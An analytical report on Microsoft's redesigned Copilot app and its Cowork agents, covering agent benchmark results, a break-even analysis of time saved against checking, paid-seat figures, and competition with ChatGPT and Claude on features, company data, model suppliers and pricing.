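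The researchers also tested two ways to improve an agent's harness by letting it learn from tasks with a single kind of file. Scores on new single-file-type tasks rose by 4.9 and 2.6 points. On tasks with several kinds of file, one method made almost no difference and the other lowered the score by 1.7 points. A better Excel agent may therefore still produce a workbook that contradicts the slides.

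*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with the same leading surnames, tests agents on whole projects. Working with 13 experts, the team rebuilt 11 real projects, including financial due diligence, contract drafting and drug safety reporting, and divided them into 150 subtasks. The agent has to build on its own earlier files while new material and client feedback arrive, so an early mistake can spoil later work.

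Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65.0 out of 100 for the finished projects, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Opus 5 reached 90 points on half the subtasks. Microsoft added two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, to Cowork in November, and they would probably score higher.

All seven systems in the test scored between 11.3 and 18.5 points lower on the finished projects than on the individual steps. In one project, the closing memo and the task list gave different reasons for the delay. In another, the register still listed a decision as current after a later one had replaced it. Robin's email to the supplier with the outdated delivery date was the same kind of mistake. A reviewer who opens one file at a time can easily miss these mistakes, because each file looks right by itself.

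### When checking uses up the saving

Suppose the account manager needs 40 minutes to write a customer briefing by hand. With Cowork, she spends 10 minutes explaining the job, which saves her 30. Checking the result takes another 10, so she saves 20 minutes overall if the briefing is good. If it is useless, she has lost the 20 minutes she spent explaining and checking, and still has to write the briefing herself.

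If a share *p* of the briefings is useless, she saves an average of 20 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* minutes, or 20 − 40*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is 50%. In general, the break-even failure rate is the agent's saving minus the checking time, divided by the time the job takes by hand. The table shows this rate for jobs of different lengths on which the agent always saves 30 minutes before checking.

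| Time by hand | Break-even with 10 minutes of checking | Break-even with 20 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 67% | 33% |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 25% |
| 60 minutes | 33% | 17% |
| 120 minutes | 17% | 8% |

The first row is the most favourable case, in which the agent does the whole job and needs no explanation. On longer jobs, the same 30 minutes is a smaller part of the work, and a failed job takes longer to redo. Checking time matters just as much and varies by task. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people said checking took less time than usual for 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, but more time for 30% of the presentations.

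Most users don't throw away a flawed draft, which makes Copilot more likely to save them time. If every briefing had a mistake that the account manager could correct in 15 minutes, she would still save five minutes each time. Many users at the Department for Work and Pensions described Copilot's output as a useful starting point that needed editing.

Mistakes that she doesn't notice take more time to fix. Suppose 10% of the briefings are useless and she catches four out of five of those. Redoing the ones she catches reduces her average saving from 20 minutes to 16.8. The other 2% go to the customer, and if each takes four hours to put right, her average saving falls by another 4.8 minutes to 12. Without any checking, she would save only six minutes on average. On these assumptions, checking saves time overall if the average mistake that reaches the customer takes more than two and three quarter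 hours to put right. A wrong price in an offer could easily take that long, but a clumsy sentence in an internal note wouldn't.

Cowork's approval requests make users check a little, but the account manager can approve an email in seconds without opening the attached workbook.

At $40 an hour, those 12 minutes are worth $8, and a medium Cowork task costs $4 to $7 in credits. Her employer would gain $1 to $4 per briefing, before paying for the licence.

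### How far the results apply to the new app

The trials tested a version of Copilot that used models from 2023 and 2024 and mainly summarised and drafted text. The British result for Excel is probably out of date, since Copilot can now build formulas and pivot tables itself. The time saved on email is more likely to have lasted, because the licence still covers that work and the models have improved.

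If Dillon and colleagues are right that the obstacle is the need for coworkers to agree, better models alone wouldn't shorten meetings. An Autopilot that settles questions in Teams before anyone books a call might help, but it could also add meetings, as it did in Microsoft's demonstration. The large differences in Copilot use between firms will probably persist. In the randomised trial, a worker's employer predicted how often they used Copilot better than their previous habits with email, meetings and documents did.

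Self-reported time savings will be even harder to trust for Autopilot than for a chatbot. The marketing manager can at least compare the time she spends on a draft from Chat with the time she usually needs to write one. If Robin sends 30 reminders in a week, the manager has to guess how many she would have sent herself and whether the suppliers would have delivered on time without them.

The benchmark results may not carry over to Copilot, because it runs its models in Microsoft's own harness, and a different harness can change scores a great deal. In EvoCowork, on jobs with several kinds of file, GLM 5.3 scored 30.62 in Claude Code but only 6.88 in OpenCode, another harness. Cowork also has to find the right emails and spreadsheets through Work IQ, whereas the benchmark gives the agent its files. On the other hand, the account manager knows her customer and can correct Cowork halfway through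 a task.

A company could collect better evidence itself by giving Cowork to a randomly chosen half of its account managers for three months. An experienced colleague could score a sample of briefings from both halves without knowing who had used Cowork. The company would also need to record the hours people spend checking and correcting the briefings, including people who only receive them.

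## Why Microsoft rebuilt Copilot and how it competes with ChatGPT and Claude

In early 2026 only about one in thirty of Microsoft's business users had a paid Copilot licence, and the two companies that supply most of Copilot's AI models were selling their own office agents. Microsoft designed the new app to help with both problems.

### How many people pay

Microsoft first published the number of paid Copilot seats in January (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The table compares each count with the 450 million Microsoft 365 business seats that Microsoft reported at the time.

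| Reported in | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.7% |
| October 2026 | No new count | Unknown |

In May, Herrera wrote that less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot, which fits the April count. The total Microsoft reported in July was higher, at 30 million seats, because it had sold about ten million more in three months, twice as many as in the quarter before.

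The percentages are rough. Microsoft 365 has been adding business seats at 5–6% a year, so the July share was probably closer to 6.5%. The 450 million also include many frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, whose employers may never want to buy them a $30 assistant. The Copilot count leaves out households and everyone who uses Copilot Chat without a licence.

A paid seat doesn't mean a regular user either, because one contract can add several hundred thousand seats before most of those employees have opened the app. On the July call, Microsoft named 14 organisations with very large purchases or rollouts, covering almost two million people in total. They include NHS England, with 505,000 staff, and the accounting firm EY, with 400,000.

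In October Microsoft reported growth rates instead of a new total. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) lists daily users as rising nearly 50% over one quarter and more than fivefold over a year. Without a starting number, nobody outside Microsoft can calculate the number of users from these rates. It is also unclear whether the rates include users without a licence.

### The pressure from Claude Cowork and ChatGPT

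Most of Microsoft's revenue from office software comes from charging per employee, and agents could reduce the number of employees who need it. If a firm with 100 employees uses agents to do the work of 20 and doesn't replace those 20 when they leave, Microsoft loses 20 Microsoft 365 licences and any Copilot licences those employees had.

Investors began to worry about this after Anthropic released Claude Cowork in mid-January 2026. By March 9, Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14%, according to *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* (Kahn, 2026). Claude Cowork can't account for the whole fall, because Microsoft also reported its January results in those eight weeks, with a Copilot count that *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) called surprisingly small.

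Charging for agents by use gives Microsoft some protection if customers have fewer employees, because it still earns money from the agents' work. In March, Spataro told Kahn that customers wanted to pay per user "right now", but by July Microsoft was billing thousands of customers for their use of Cowork.

OpenAI added to the pressure on Microsoft. Herrera reported in May that OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its web browser, and OpenAI unveiled a combined app in July. By the end of July, Anthropic had built Cowork into the main Claude app, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026). Microsoft's customers still had to switch between several Copilots, which they disliked.

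Andreou responded by cutting as well as combining. In an internal memo, he wrote that his team had "stripped out what wasn't working" and that Copilot should focus on "real work" (The Decoder, *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*). When the new app appeared, Annie Pearl, a corporate vice president for Copilot, said in an interview that the aim was an "all-in-one productivity suite" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*).

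### How the three apps compare

OpenAI and Anthropic change their apps every few weeks, so the table gives the dates when they introduced the main features that compete with Copilot's. The current versions can probably do more.

| | Copilot, early December 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks | Cowork, generally available | Agent mode, July 2025; combined app, July 2026 | Cowork, January 2026 |
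| Software for non-programmers | Code, in early access | Small web apps in the Canvas panel, January 2025 | Small apps called Artifacts, June 2024 |
| Background work | Autopilot, in early access | Scheduled tasks, January 2025; overnight research in Pulse, September 2025 | Scheduled tasks in Cowork, February 2026 |
| Office files | Full editing inside the app | Creates spreadsheets and slides, July 2025 | Creates and edits files, September 2025; Excel add-in, October 2025 |
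| Company data | Work IQ, built in | Connectors, including SharePoint and OneDrive | Connectors, including Microsoft 365 from October 2025 |
| Price for a business | $30 per user per month on top of Microsoft 365, plus credits | $25 per user per month for small teams in 2025 | $25 per user per month for small teams in 2025 |

For delegated tasks, the main difference at first was where the agent worked. Claude Cowork ran on the user's own computer, in folders the user had let it access, while Microsoft's Cowork ran in the customer's tenant. "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug," Spataro told Kahn. That was true for the account manager's briefing, because her material is in email and Teams. But a bookkeeper with 200 scanned invoices in a folder on her laptop would have found Claude Cowork more convenient.

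Spataro also objected that Claude Cowork couldn't reach company data in the cloud. That was overstated even in March, because Anthropic already offered business customers a connector that let Claude search Outlook, Teams and SharePoint.

Microsoft's rivals had offered something like Code for well over a year before it arrived. A bookkeeper could have asked Claude for an invoice tracker in 2024 and had a working page within minutes. But she would have had trouble sharing it safely with colleagues, which is the problem Copilot Managed Runtime is meant to solve. Someone who needs only a calculator for personal use gains little from waiting for Code.

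Autopilot is more ambitious than the scheduled tasks in the table, which only repeat an instruction at a set time. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks, they ran only while the user's computer was awake. Microsoft may have a lead, but few customers can test Autopilot yet. Herrera reported in September that Microsoft would decide on a wider release based partly on testers' ratings.

Microsoft's position is strongest with Office files, because it owns the apps used to edit them. Anthropic's Excel add-in reduces that advantage by putting Claude in a panel beside the open workbook, much as Microsoft has long done with Copilot. A finance department that likes Claude can therefore use it without giving up Excel.

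### Does Copilot know the company better?

Microsoft's main argument against both rivals is Work IQ. Spataro writes that it "sets Copilot apart" and that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data, with 90 billion emails added every week. Copilot searches only a customer's own share of that data, so these totals don't help any one customer.

A connector can reach much of the same material as Work IQ. When an employee asks ChatGPT about a contract, the connector searches SharePoint with that employee's permissions and passes the matching text to the model. Work IQ can also use information such as whom the employee works with and what people said in a meeting to find what is relevant. This should help more with a vague question like "What did we promise this customer?" than with a request for a named contract, which almost any search can find.

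No independent tests of this are known. Microsoft has published comparisons of Copilot with the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using the same prompts for each, but Microsoft chose the prompts, so the comparisons are advertising. A company could run a fairer test by giving each assistant 50 questions its staff asked last month and having people score the answers without knowing which assistant gave them.

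A company that uses a connector to link ChatGPT to SharePoint lets another supplier process its documents, so its lawyers and security staff have to check that supplier's terms and settings. They have usually done most of this work already for Copilot. If the company keeps its mail and files with Google, Microsoft is the additional supplier to check, and Work IQ has little to search.

Prices are hard to compare because the plans include different things. A firm that needs Word and Excel pays for Microsoft 365 whichever assistant it chooses, so only the assistant's additional cost matters. For a firm of 100, Copilot Business at its normal $21 is cheaper than the $25 its rivals charged small teams in 2025. But those rival plans included a limited amount of agent work, whereas every Cowork task uses credits. Copilot will probably cost less if employees mostly ask questions, but it may not if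 they delegate tasks to agents every day.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Microsoft competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has also worked with both. It committed $13 billion to a partnership with OpenAI, and Copilot originally ran only on OpenAI's models. Cowork, Microsoft's joint project with Anthropic, initially ran on a Claude model.

Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both buy computing power from Microsoft. In the year to June, slightly more than a tenth of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from companies that develop leading AI models. ChatGPT also uses Web IQ, Microsoft's service for giving agents information from the web.

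*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is nearly $7 billion a year. By comparison, 30 million Copilot licences would bring in $10.8 billion a year if every customer paid the full $30 a month, which many don't. Microsoft will therefore earn a good deal from Anthropic even if Claude takes customers from Copilot.

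Microsoft presents its dependence on several suppliers as a benefit to customers. Spataro told Kahn that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". When Anthropic's models move ahead, a company that has trained its staff on ChatGPT has to switch tools or wait. In Copilot, Auto can send work to the better model, and most employees won't notice. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries went through Auto in the quarter to September.

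This also helps Microsoft in negotiations. If Anthropic raises its prices, Microsoft can send more work to OpenAI or to its own cheaper MAI models. Microsoft said in July that one MAI model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost. Nadella gave another reason in CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, arguing that customers shouldn't be "left high and dry" if a model disappears.

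But a supplier can release a new feature in its own app first. Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January, and Microsoft's version reached all licensed customers five months later, in June. By the time the account manager's employer could buy Cowork from Microsoft, one of its competitors could have used Claude's version for most of a sales season.

The delay was in the product, not the models, which now reach Copilot quickly. But a good agent also needs a harness that suits its model. Anthropic can develop its models and harness together, while Microsoft's shared harness has to suit models from many companies.

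Microsoft's own models are unlikely to end its dependence on rivals soon. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, says Microsoft wants its models to come close to the leading ones within three to six months of their release. Models that far behind are good enough for sorting email or adding a column to a spreadsheet, but Microsoft would still have to buy from its rivals for the hardest work.

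Company data looks like a more lasting advantage than a choice of models. Any software firm can offer several models, and many do, but few have a customer's mail, meetings and files in one place with the permissions already set. Connectors would weaken this advantage if they became good enough that employees stopped noticing the difference. Microsoft has some protection because it charges for searches that other software makes through the Work IQ APIs.

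### Has Microsoft given up on the personal chatbot?

Kahan (2026), writing on the Israeli news site ynet, describes the redesign as a complete retreat from the competition for personal users, after Microsoft spent two years trying to make Copilot a companion for conversation, study and leisure. The article, *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* ("Microsoft gives up"), draws on a Bloomberg report about the September presentation. Kahan suggests that cost was a likely reason, because free users' chats need expensive computing power, while companies pay $30 a month for each licence.

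The evidence for some kind of retreat is good. Microsoft removed podcasts and took its mascot out of voice conversations, and Andreou made work the priority in the memo. Herrera reported in May that the consumer chatbot had far fewer active users than OpenAI's and Google's. In September he described the new app as a return to basics, with the most capable technology aimed at businesses.

People can still sign in to the merged product with a personal account, and a free version remains, so the ynet article exaggerates in calling it exclusively for business customers. Microsoft tells home users that Copilot can help them "with work or at home" and gives subscribers higher limits than free users. It has also begun testing Code with some household subscribers.

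Microsoft has a financial reason to keep household Microsoft 365 subscribers. Revenue from their subscriptions rose 24% in the quarter to June and 17% in the following quarter, helped by an earlier price increase. A parent who uses Copilot for a budget in Excel may keep paying for the subscription, while someone who only chats with the free version costs Microsoft money and may never pay.

Microsoft still wants households as customers, but mainly for office software. It seems to have stopped competing to be the assistant people talk to about their health, hobbies or dinner. Meta is competing for that role with Muse, an app whose personal agents can order food and go through bank statements.

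### Reactions since September

Microsoft's shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading on October 28, when the company published its quarterly results. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, cites the earnings and Azure's 48% growth. The rise is therefore weak evidence about Copilot. Herrera wrote that investors had been anxious about Copilot after its slow start and wanted proof that it brings in solid revenue.

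Nadella told investors that user satisfaction had risen nearly 20% in a quarter to a record high, and that the number of customers paying for credits had grown by more than 75%. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't measure the effect of the redesign, because the quarter ended five days after the announcement, before customers had Home. The number of paying customers was also small to begin with, because Microsoft had only started billing for Cowork that summer.

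Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office customers to accept usage-based charges more slowly than programmers did. Within days of the announcement, Office Watch had called cost the bigger story behind the new app. Wayne Roye, who runs the Microsoft reseller Troinet, told Millward that he sees more value in repeatable AI systems with measurable results than in agents customised for each organisation. By that standard, a shared application on Managed Runtime is easier to sell than an Autopilot that every employee sets up differently.

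Before the launch, The Next Web warned that putting so much into one app could deepen users' fatigue with Copilot. Users had already protested against a floating Copilot button in Office until Microsoft let them hide it. Home's general release in November brought the new design to far more people, including many who hadn't asked for it. Microsoft's results for October to December, which it normally publishes in late January, will be the first to cover a period when customers could use the new app.
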